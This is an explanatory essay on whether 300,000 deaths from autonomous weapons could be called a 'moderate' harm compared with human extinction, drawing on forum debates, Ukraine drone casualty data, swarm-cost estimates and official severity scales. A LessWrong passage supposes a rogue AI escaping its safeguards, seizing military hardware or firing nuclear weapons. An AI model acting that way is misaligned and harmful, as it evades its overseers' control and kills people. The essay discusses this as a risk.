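# Are deaths from autonomous weapons a "moderate" harm compared with human extinction?

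## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) wrote that more than a dozen nations were working on highly capable versions for air, sea and land, and that such weapons were already in use in some conflicts. Since 2014, governments at the United Nations have discussed a treaty to ban them, and much of that discussion is about law and the conduct of war.

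A smaller debate concerns how bad deaths from autonomous weapons would be compared with human extinction, which some researchers and writers fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. Almost any war looks small by that comparison. One position is that hundreds of thousands of deaths from these weapons would be a moderate harm because humanity would survive. The opposing position is that such a toll can look moderate only from a viewpoint so remote or so narrow that nobody should judge by it.

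Suppose autonomous weapons kill 300,000 people in a war (an assumed figure, not a forecast). Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today. What could it mean to call the war a moderate harm?

### Two exchanges on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI, and many of its participants take extinction by AI seriously. Its index page *Autonomous Weapons* lists two discussions in which the disagreement was explicit.

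Lucas Pfeifer began one of them on 23 March 2023 with a short post called "Limit intelligent weapons". He proposed that the first step towards AI alignment, the project of making AI systems do what people want of them, is to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill people. He granted that such machines might kill more precisely and might spare soldiers the most dangerous work, but he thought neither benefit justified the risk that the machines would turn on the people they were supposed to protect. In a later comment, Pfeifer argued that a language model that escaped its safeguards could do only as much damage as the systems it broke into allowed, so the most dangerous rogue AI would be one that got into military hardware. The more intelligent the hardware, the more harm the AI could do before somebody destroyed it, with the complete collapse of society as the worst case.

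One commenter answered that human weapons, horrific as they are, "can only cause localized tragedies". Even if an AI fired every nuclear weapon in the world, the commenter argued, millions or possibly billions of people would die and civilization might collapse or fall back by centuries, but humanity would survive. The commenter saw the danger of extinction in an AI that competed with humans for land and resources, as *Homo sapiens* once competed with the Neanderthals. Species more often die out because another species takes their habitat than because it hunts them down.

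"Localized" is an odd word here, because a war that kills billions of people is not local in any ordinary sense. The word fits only if it means "leaves survivors", which is true of every disaster in recorded history. The factual premise has better support than the wording. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish put the chance of extinction from a full-scale exchange between the major powers at under 1 percent, given a world total of about 14,000 warheads. He added that the chance might rise if states deployed many more warheads or changed their designs. This is one person's estimate, and it is more careful than the commenter's flat denial.

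Another participant in the thread argued that giving an AI weapons hardly affects the risk of extinction. If the AI uses them in ways its operators do not want, either the operators eventually stop it and some people are still alive, or they never do, which means it was capable enough to have acquired weapons without anyone's help. In both cases, handing over the weapons did not determine whether everyone died, so it could matter only for smaller-scale harms. The participant added that those harms allow a second chance.

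I doubt

 that the argument works as it stands. Whether operators can stop a machine may depend on what it controls on the first day, and an AI that could never have built an arsenal might still be unstoppable once somebody had given it one. Pfeifer's worry was about just such a system. But suppose the argument does work. It then shows that autonomous weapons add little to the chance of extinction. It leaves open how bad it is when they kill some people and spare the rest.

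Several participants in the thread kept these matters separate. One opposed most weapons "for human reasons" but denied that they would make a future superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, any more dangerous. Another accepted that restricting AI's access to weapons might save lives, but thought it would do nothing to prevent extinction. The post's score, minus 11 points in the forum's index, is also a poor guide to what readers thought of the killing. A moderator who had voted it down called a global ban on autonomous weapons a reasonable idea, but objected that the post assumed, without argument, that a ban was the first step towards alignment.

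In the other discussion, from 6 April 2024, a user named Justausername asked how the growing military use of AI to kill people affected readers' "p(doom)", forum shorthand for the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Several answers treated such weapons as nearly irrelevant to extinction, and Justausername reacted with dismay. The reasoning behind such answers is that a superintelligence would not need ready-made weapons to kill everyone, so their spread barely changes the odds.

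Part of the trouble was that the question was worded with horror at the killing but was about the probability of doom. The 300,000 deaths affect the answer only if they make doom more or less likely. Someone could answer "no change" and still think the killing monstrous, but a reader who expected horror can easily take that answer to mean that the deaths were no great harm.

### What the terms cover

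Definitions of an autonomous weapon agree on the main points but differ on details, such as whether to mention lethality. A joint paper that the United States submitted to the UN talks in 2023 described weapons that can identify, select and engage targets "with lethal force" without further intervention by an operator. Article 36 (2023), a British organisation that works on weapons and civilian harm, objected to the word "lethal", arguing that death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon.

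The objection affects which deaths are counted. Pfeifer defined an intelligent lethal machine as one whose hardware and software specialise in identifying and killing humans. A weapon built to hunt tanks would not meet that definition, even though attacking a tank can kill its crew. Russell's definition covers attacks on objects as well as people. It fits better here because a death toll should include people killed inside a vehicle or building as well as those a machine singled out.

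A second difference, over how much human involvement autonomy excludes, has practical consequences. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes these as systems that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. The usual definitions exclude only "further" involvement, meaning involvement after the weapon is activated. Excluding all involvement would rule out almost every weapon, since a person builds it and a person normally sends it out. If a commander launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the drones are autonomous weapons. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a distance is not one, and neither is a program that recommends targets to an officer who approves each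 strike. The 2024 question about military AI covered all of these, so it was broader than a question about autonomous weapons.

Human extinction means the death of every human being, with no descendants. A disaster that killed 8 billion people but left scattered survivors who had children would not count as extinction.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Examples include extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers, even if people live on for thousands of years. Pfeifer's worst case, the collapse of society, would therefore qualify only if the survivors could not rebuild. It is also unclear whether the commenter's nuclear war would qualify, because "set back by centuries" suggests a recovery, while "collapse" leaves that open. The supposition about 300,000 deaths does not involve a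 collapse, whether permanent or temporary.

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. A war that kills 300,000 people is equally severe whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. Priority is how much attention or money a risk should get, which depends on its severity, its probability and what anyone can do about it. A p(doom) estimate is a probability, so it doesn't measure the severity of a war or its priority.

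### Four claims inside "moderate harm"

Nobody in the 2023 thread calls deaths from autonomous weapons "moderate". The adjective does appear in a neighbouring argument. The essay *Roko's Moral Life* complains that people are bad at comparing "real, moderate harms with hypothetical, extreme ones", but its examples are misinformation, accidents and surveillance, and it does not apply the word to a war. The position that 300,000 such deaths are a moderate harm is therefore best treated as a position, whoever may hold it. It could amount to any of the following:

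- The ranking claim: 300,000 deaths from autonomous weapons are less bad than human extinction.
- The gap claim: they are less bad by a huge factor.
- The mildness claim: they are not grave in themselves.
- The attention claim: they deserve less attention than extinction does.

The ranking claim is very hard to deny. If all 8.2 billion people alive today die, the dead include the 300,000 who would have died in the war. As long as the manner of death is no worse in the war, extinction is at least as bad for each person and worse for nearly all of them. This argument doesn't depend on arithmetic or on any view about future generations. Someone who thought it would be better if there were no people might reject the conclusion, but few participants in the debate think that.

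Even if extinction is worse than the war, it may not be vastly worse. Let *W* be the badness of the war and *E* the badness of extinction. The ranking claim is that *E* > *W*. The gap claim is that *E* is at least *k* times *W*, for some very large number *k*. If *E* were only a tenth greater than *W*, the ranking claim would be true and the gap claim false. The gap claim also needs a measure of badness on which "times as bad" makes sense. Death counts provide such a measure only if badness is proportional to the number of deaths, which is a further assumption. Someone who thinks that deaths of different people cannot be added into a total can accept the ranking claim and still deny that extinction is any particular number of times worse.

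I think most of the disagreement is about the mildness claim, which is also where the inference is weakest. A harm can be grave however much worse extinction would be. A house fire that kills a family is less bad than an earthquake that kills a hundred thousand people, by a very large factor if deaths are the measure, but it is still grave. Whether a harm is grave depends on what it does to the people who suffer it, not on whether something far worse exists. If being far enough from extinction made a harm mild, there might never have been a grave war, because every war in history fell short of extinction.

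Some people are alarmed by these weapons but doubt that AI will cause extinction. The newsletter essay *Anthropic vs Pentagon* calls that dispute "incredibly dangerous, not because of any existential risk" but because people can use AI to victimize other people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, reprinted similar remarks from Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan is sceptical that the current course of AI development will lead to extinction, and he calls the suggestion of putting today's language models in a fully lethal autonomous weapon "ludicrous". His remark is about whether the models are fit for the job, and he doesn't estimate deaths, but his alarm doesn't depend on believing that everyone will die.

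The attention claim also depends on how likely each harm is and how much people can do about it, which the other three claims leave out. Extinction could be far worse than the war and yet so unlikely, or so hard to prevent, that the next hour of work would be better spent on the war. The reverse is possible too. One participant in the 2023 thread objected to Pfeifer's call to "focus" on weapons because attention is limited, and more of it for weapons would mean less for preventing the death of everyone. A person can make this argument for the attention claim and still regard 300,000 deaths as an atrocity. A reply in the same thread pointed out that halting intelligent weapons has far more support than a general ban on AI research. That argument is about what people can achieve, and it would hold even if the gap in severity were enormous.

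*Roko's Moral Life* accepts the word "moderate" for the present harms of AI but argues that they should get more attention than they do, because they are certain and people are suffering them now. Opponents might call this a "more parochial perspective", to borrow a phrase from a forum discussion of nuclear war. But the essay's position is consistent, which it could not be if "less bad" and "less deserving of attention" meant the same thing.

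## How many people autonomous weapons could kill

No good record exists for checking the assumed toll of 300,000. Ukraine and the United Nations publish counts of drone casualties, but those counts do not show how many of the drones chose their own targets.

### What the casualty figures cover

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. This difference from a piloted drone is hard to observe, because a video of the explosion can look the same in both cases.

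Programs that recommend targets complicate the count further. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputed the account. If the account is right, a person still approved each strike, so the resulting deaths do not count as deaths from autonomous weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn about this kind of approval, saying that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on control and is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea what the weapon is doing or why.

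The largest figure for drone casualties comes from the Ukrainian Defence Ministry, which announced on 27 October 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. According to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses that Ukraine's General Staff counted in September, or about 70 percent. Latvian intelligence attributes a similar share of both armies' casualties to drones, 70 to 80 percent, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*.

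The 302,000 losses reported in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) include soldiers who survived their wounds, so the figure is not a death toll like the 300,000 in the example. It is also Ukraine's claim about its enemy. The ministry says it has every hit on video, but Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can.

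The total looks high beside an outside estimate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put Russian casualties from all weapons at nearly 1.2 million by the end of 2025. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate of about 1.4 million by the end of June 2026, an increase of roughly 33,000 a month. The ministry's figure works out at about 30,000 a month from drones alone. If drones cause 70 percent of losses, the total from all weapons would be about 43,000 a month.

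Nobody outside the two governments can say confidently how many of the 302,000 died. Kyiv Independent's *Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before* (2026) quotes a source in the Ukrainian president's office who put deaths at roughly 35 percent of Russian losses until 2025. President Zelensky put them at 62 percent in March 2026. The newspaper could not verify the figures. Applying these percentages to the drone total gives roughly 106,000 to 187,000 deaths in ten months.

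Civilian deaths from drones are far fewer. UN monitors count only the cases they can verify, so their figures are minimums. Short-range drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Human Rights Mission* (2026). They killed another 418 in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026), and 68 in October. All weapons together killed 2,957 civilians between January and October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

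People seem to have steered most of these short-range drones. Bluewin's *UN* (2026) reports that drones whose pilots wear video goggles killed or injured 2,800 people in the first half of the year. That almost matches the UN total for short-range drones in the same months, so the two labels probably cover the same weapons.

The role of autonomy in the military toll is less clear. Stars and Stripes (2026), in its account of a CSIS report, describes a system in the war that uses AI to analyse live video day and night "to identify and strike targets". It is unclear from this description whether a person approves each strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, tracks targets autonomously with a commercial Nvidia computer. But a drone that tracks a target chosen by a pilot is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used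 here. The researchers also complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in combat.

The evidence from other wars has the same gap. In Libya in 2020, fighters used the Turkish Kargu drone, whose maker advertised an "autonomous hit" capability, but that does not establish that the drones attacked on their own. Based on public evidence, autonomous weapons may have killed anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand people so far.

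### How a few people could kill hundreds of thousands

The argument that these weapons could kill on a much larger scale is therefore a forecast. Its best-known advocates are Stuart Russell and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. They worry more about very large numbers of small, cheap drones that hunt people than about robot tanks.

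The argument that autonomous weapons could kill many people starts from how few people are needed to use them. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a weapon scalable if its users can do more harm simply by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers and practically a whole country to support them, whereas a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. Aguirre similarly defines a weapon of mass destruction as one with which a single person can directly kill many people without commanding an army. In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell said that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want".

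Software already lets commercial drones fly between obstacles and lock onto a particular person. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) sees no practical way to stop this software from spreading once somebody adapts it for killing. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he says colleagues told him they could build, as a class project, a drone that enters a building, finds an individual and kills them. He also says Switzerland's defence department made some to test whether they would work, and they did.

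Russell expects special-purpose chips to shrink the weapon to a few centimetres across, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. In 2017 he said that each would cost $20 to $50 and that one truckload could wipe out a medium-sized city (Synced, 2017). Aguirre is more cautious. He assumes that a drone costs $100 and that half of the drones kill somebody, then doubles the cost to cover delivery, which makes $400 per death. At that rate, killing 300,000 people would take 600,000 drones and cost $120 million.

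The final step in the argument is the attacker's motive. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm would leave the buildings standing in a city that the attacker may want to own. It could also pick out people by uniform, face or apparent ethnicity. Aguirre thinks this selectivity makes the weapons more likely to be used, partly because attackers could tell themselves that they were killing only those who deserved it.

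The cost depends heavily on the share of drones that kill someone. If that share is *s* and each drone's price is *p* dollars, Aguirre's method gives a cost per death of 2*p*/*s*. If *s* is 5 percent instead of 50, the same 300,000 deaths take 6 million drones and $1.2 billion. A government could pay that, but few terrorist groups could.

An attack from a single container depends just as much on smaller chips, because it requires a smaller drone that Russell predicted but that did not yet exist in 2022. He wrote that year that a fully autonomous drone still had to be about 50 centimetres wide to carry its computer and power supply. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres. If each drone takes up a space 50 centimetres square and 15 centimetres high, fewer than 2,000 fit inside, and an attacker would need more than 300 containers to move 600,000 of them.

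Somebody also has to manufacture the drones, and Russell names mass production as the remaining barrier. Dagens reports that Russia plans a drone factory in Belarus with an output of up to 100,000 a year, and at that pace 600,000 would take six years. Small drones might be quicker to make, but making that many would still be a large industrial project and hard to hide. Aguirre partly agrees, since he thinks small states that build or buy such weapons are a far greater danger than a rogue terrorist group. Russell expects small numbers of home-made weapons to raise civilian casualties in an atrocity (which may include the wounded) from the tens to the hundreds. He predicts "tens of thousands to, eventually, millions of casualties" only for swarms.

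Defences could also limit the number of deaths. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became a defence analyst, told Breaking Defense that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets, and that investment in countermeasures will grow with the threat. Small drones also have short ranges, and people can go indoors. Russell expects countermeasures too. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, he responded to the question of whether anything would work against millions of drones by saying, "I feel like we don’t want to find out." That is a reason for caution, but not an estimate of how many drones would get through. In Ukraine, nets and patrols now protect many roads near the front, but civilian deaths from short-range drones still nearly doubled in a year.

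A single surprise attack by a handful of terrorists is therefore unlikely to kill 300,000 people. A campaign of weeks or months is more plausible, if a government with factories carries it out against people without air defences. It would still need far fewer killers than any comparable massacre in the past.

### The case that they would save lives

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued against the campaign to ban autonomous weapons in a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army's research office. Robot soldiers are attractive because nobody dies when a shell destroys one.

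The standard worry is that governments would go to war more often if they had no soldiers to lose. If civilians make up a share *c* of the deaths in a typical war, and machines replace every soldier on both sides, each war kills *c* times as many people as before. Total deaths then rise only if the number of wars grows by a factor of more than 1/*c*. Bogosian took *c* to be one half, a figure from a 1989 study by Eckhardt, so the number of wars would have to more than double. If civilians make up three quarters of the dead, an increase of just over a third is enough.

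Bogosian had calculated in an undergraduate paper that robots would raise total casualties only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought casualties could rise or fall, with better prospects in wars of national security than in foreign interventions. He therefore claimed only that opponents of autonomous weapons had no clear case that the weapons would increase deaths, not that he had shown they would save lives.

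He added that remotely controlled vehicles also keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomy would leave governments about as tempted to fight. This is a fair point, but it also weakens his own case, because if remote control already protects soldiers, autonomy adds little to their safety.

Russell had earlier attacked an assumption behind such arguments, that robots would kill in the same places and circumstances as the soldiers they replace. He compared it to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. He also objected to the idea that robots would follow the laws of war better than people do. He argued that anyone who doubts that the trained soldiers of civilized countries can follow these laws should not trust dictators and terrorists to program their robots to follow them.

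Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to lead to more wars, even assuming the weapons do not increase civilian casualties, because leaders who lose few soldiers face few political consequences at home for an invasion. Weaker opponents who have no enemy soldiers to kill may turn to terrorism and assassination. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how many more wars there would be, and the answer to Bogosian depends on that number.

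In the comments under Bogosian's post, one commenter warned that autonomous weapons could become the cheapest form of terrorism. Someone replied that a bullet already kills for a quarter of a dollar. The answer was that most of the cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce.

Russell's comparison with Kalashnikovs depends on the same fact, and the calculation about replacing soldiers does not account for it. In a massacre of unarmed people, *c* is close to 1, so replacing the killers with machines saves almost nobody.

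Both men could be right about the cases they have in mind, because automation might spare soldiers in ordinary wars and also make an occasional massacre possible. If it spared 10,000 soldiers a year, one additional massacre of 300,000 people every thirty years would cancel the gain, even without counting any chance that autonomous weapons help to start a nuclear war. There is no good estimate of how many soldiers automation would spare or how many people would die in additional massacres.

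### Gross and net deaths

Russell's forecasts of casualties from swarms are for gross deaths, the number of people a weapon kills. Bogosian's argument is about net deaths, the total number of deaths with the weapon minus the number there would have been without it. The two are therefore compatible, though they can seem to contradict each other.

Counts of deaths in the war in Ukraine vary widely. The Kyiv Independent cites a CSIS estimate of 275,000 to 325,000 Russian battlefield deaths from February 2022 to December 2025. The 300,000 deaths in the running example are in the middle of that range, so a toll of that size doesn't require a new kind of weapon. By the end of June 2026, CSIS thought the number could be as high as 450,000. If so, the war has killed more Russian soldiers than all other Russian and Soviet conflicts since 1945 combined, according to The Debrief (2026).

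Drones now cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, but shells and rifles would have caused some of those casualties if there had been no drones. On CSIS estimates, Russian casualties averaged about 26,000 a month up to the end of 2025 and about 33,000 a month in the first half of 2026, an increase of about a quarter. Deaths seem to have risen faster. The top of the CSIS range for deaths grew by 125,000 in those six months, or about 21,000 a month, compared with an earlier average of about 7,000 a month. Some of that increase may come from revisions to older figures. Tactics also changed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of drones.

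A net figure would also have to subtract the people drones kept alive. CSIS estimates that Russia lost two or three soldiers for each Ukrainian during much of the war and nearly eight in the first half of 2026, and it credits drones, some of them AI-enabled, with much of this. The Ukrainian ministry likewise says drones save its soldiers' lives by keeping the enemy away from their positions.

The gross and net tolls would differ even more in a case like the Rwandan genocide. In about a hundred days in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, and many of the killers used machetes and clubs. If the organisers had used swarms of autonomous drones instead, the gross toll of autonomous weapons would have included all of these deaths, but the net toll might have been close to zero, since the same people would have died by other means.

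It might also have been very large. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing. The organisers had to find those people and persuade or threaten them, and some Rwandans refused and hid their neighbours. Someone with a swarm of autonomous weapons would not need to recruit people to kill. In a country where too few people would agree to take part, the weapons could allow a genocide to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and almost all of those deaths would be net deaths.

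The gross count, which includes people whom other weapons would otherwise have killed, is the more natural one to compare with extinction. The comparison is about how bad it is that 300,000 people die in a war, and that many die whether or not artillery would otherwise have killed them. Net deaths matter more for judging a proposed ban, because a ban saves only the people whom no other weapon would have killed.

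No ban on autonomous weapons is close. The Seventh Review Conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference's compromise gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant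 achievement", as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that, a month earlier, had voiced support in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations. The general law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

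## What the word "moderate" measures

"Tall", "expensive" and "moderate" are gradable adjectives, which describe properties that things can have to different degrees. These words have no fixed cutoff. Whether one applies depends on the comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing against. A man of 190 centimetres is tall for an office worker but short for a professional basketball player.

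On one common account in linguistics, "x is expensive" means that x costs at least as much as some standard set by the context. The linguist Christopher Kennedy notes that the standard should be considerably higher when people are discussing missions to outer space, so the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. A traveller can truthfully say that the coffee in Japan was expensive and that NASA's Pathfinder mission to Mars was not, even though the mission cost far more than the coffee.

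"Moderate" is a little more complicated because it needs one standard to separate moderate harms from slight ones and another to separate them from severe ones. A harm of severity *s* is moderate when *a* ≤ *s* < *b*, and somebody has to choose both *a* and *b*.

"Moderate", like "small", describes a thing relative to others of its kind. A small asteroid is small only for an asteroid, and one that is a hundred metres across could destroy a city. Similarly, if people who study extinction call a war a moderate catastrophe, they are saying that it is moderate for a catastrophe. It could still be one of the worst things to happen in a century.

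Phrases such as "compared to" narrow the class further. Kennedy's *Vagueness and Comparison* includes the example "The Eiffel Tower is not tall compared to the Sears Tower." The sentence is true, since the towers are about 330 and 442 metres high, but the Eiffel Tower is still very tall for a building. Likewise, 300,000 deaths are not a large harm compared with extinction. That is the ranking claim or, at most, the gap claim. If a speaker keeps the adjective but drops "compared with extinction", listeners supply their own comparison class, probably other wars, and hear the mildness claim.

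A toll of 300,000 deaths is very high for a war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose records many researchers use, classes a conflict as a war once fighting kills 1,000 people in a calendar year.

A defender of "moderate" could reply that "grave" is gradable too, so the critics also need to give a comparison class. That is true of "grave", but some words for harm don't need one. An injury is fatal if the person dies of it, whatever it is compared with. Each of the 300,000 people suffers a fatal harm, but the two sides have to grade a very large number of these harms taken together, and for that they need a scale.

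### Two scales from one death to 8.2 billion

The obvious scale is linear, with each death adding the same distance. An outcome's position is then the number of deaths divided by the 8.2 billion people alive, which for 300,000 deaths is about 0.004 percent. On a one-metre ruler with extinction at the far end, the war would be less than a twentieth of a millimetre from zero. The Second World War, at roughly 70 million deaths, would be less than a centimetre from zero.

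On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10 deaths to 100 is as long as the step from 100 million to a billion. If the scale starts at one death, the position of *d* deaths is log *d* / log *N*. For 300,000 deaths, that is 5.48 divided by 9.91, or about 55 percent of the way along. The midpoint is the square root of 8.2 billion, about 90,000 deaths. On the same one-metre ruler, the war is now at 55 centimetres and the Second World War is at 79.

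Suppose someone divides each scale into five equal bands and labels them minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. On the linear scale, the minor band runs up to 1.64 billion deaths, so every war in history would count as minor. On the logarithmic scale, the moderate band runs from about 9,200 deaths to about 890,000, which includes both the war with 300,000 deaths and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

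This is probably the most respectable way to arrive at the word "moderate". But if distance on the scale measures badness, it has consequences that nobody in the debate accepts, least of all the people who worry most about extinction. Extinction, at 100, would be only 1.8 times as bad as the war, at 55. Doubling a death toll would also add the same amount of badness whatever the starting number, so a second murder would add as much as the last 4.1 billion deaths in an extinction.

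People who call the war a moderate harm usually also want to claim that extinction is worse by a huge factor. A linear scale supports that claim, because extinction would kill about 27,000 times as many people as the war. But on the same scale the war's harm is almost nothing, which few people would be willing to say. Calling the war moderate and extinction worse by a huge factor therefore requires two different scales.

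One way out is to treat the logarithmic scale as a convenience for drawing charts. Seismologists do something similar when they call an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 moderate, although each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The label helps to sort earthquakes but doesn't measure how badly a particular town has suffered. If "moderate" is that kind of label, 300,000 deaths can be moderate without being a mild harm in any sense that matters to a moral argument.

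The position on the chart also depends on where the chart begins. If it begins at 1,000 deaths instead of one, the war drops from 55 percent to about 36 percent, which moves it from the middle band to "limited". The chart can't begin at zero, because zero has no logarithm, and the death counts don't determine which other number to use.

### Severity scales in official use

Governments already use scales with a level called "moderate". The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) grades the impact of possible emergencies from 1 to 5. The scale is roughly logarithmic, and each band for deaths has an upper limit about five times that of the band before. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses the same five labels with different numbers in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). The last column of the table divides the range from one death to 8.2 billion into five equal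 logarithmic bands.

| Label | Deaths, National Risk Register | Deaths, UKHSA | Deaths, equal logarithmic bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | 0–40 | 1 to about 96 |
| Limited | 9–40 | 41–200 | about 96 to 9,200 |
| Moderate | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | about 9,200 to 890,000 |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | 1,001–5,000 | about 890,000 to 85 million |
| Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | 5,001 or more | above about 85 million |

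An outbreak that killed 500 people would have a "significant" death toll on the UK's National Risk Register scale and a "moderate" one on UKHSA's. UKHSA says some of its thresholds differ because it focuses on health. A toll of 300,000 would be in the top band on both scales, at about 300 times the National Risk Register's threshold for that band and about 60 times UKHSA's.

The top bands have no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and the death of everyone in Britain would get the same score. If the register's fivefold steps continued upwards, 300,000 deaths would be at level 8 and human extinction at level 14. Officials have no use for those levels, because the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations. The scale helps them compare threats that could plausibly occur within two to five years,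 for example to decide whether a flood is worse than a power cut.

The current edition came out in July 2026. It keeps the five labels, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a cyber-attack that the government rates as moderate, with up to 200 deaths, so the band for deaths seems to be unchanged.

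Deaths are only part of an impact score. Officials also consider essential services, the economy, security, public behaviour, the environment and Britain's international position. In 2026 they raised the impact rating for water infrastructure failure to "catastrophic" because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services, and they did not cite a new death toll.

They also score mainly the effects on Britain, even when the emergency is abroad. In the 2025 register, an attack on an ally or partner outside NATO that requires international assistance is "moderate". Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an attack of that general kind, and it has killed hundreds of thousands of people. A war on this scale could therefore be labelled "moderate" in an official document because most of the dead were not British. Someone concerned with all of humanity could hardly accept that reason.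 A nuclear miscalculation between other countries is one level higher, at "significant".

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds for the gravest category of AI risk. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act began with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, and amendments later brought its wording close to California's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

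A death toll of 300,000 is thousands of times California's threshold, but the law might not cover the war. It exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so if American forces used autonomous weapons lawfully, the deaths would fall outside the definition, however many there were. A long campaign also might not count as a single incident.

Calling 300,000 deaths moderate compared with extinction doesn't contradict these laws, even though they can count 51 deaths as a catastrophe. Legislators weren't comparing 51 deaths with extinction when they chose the threshold at which companies should have to publish safety plans and report incidents, and they had good reason to set it low.

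The official scales are still evidence about ordinary usage. A toll of 300,000 is far above the highest threshold officials define when they write about harm to the public without mentioning extinction. A speaker who calls that toll moderate to a general audience, without saying what it is being compared with, should expect people to misunderstand.

### Global catastrophes and Bostrom's grid

Researchers who study threats to all of humanity use much higher thresholds. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković drew no sharp line, but suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not count as a global catastrophe and one with 10 million would. A toll of 300,000 is about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, requires the death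 of about a tenth of the world's population or something comparably bad. A tenth is now 820 million people, about 2,700 times the toll in the example.

These thresholds are meant to define a field of study. Most disasters already have institutions that deal with them, and the researchers wanted to single out those that could overwhelm the whole world at once. A war that kills 300,000 people can fall below the threshold and still rightly concern everyone else. But people who spend their careers studying disasters above the threshold may come to see anything below it as less serious, and might then readily use a word like "moderate" for it.

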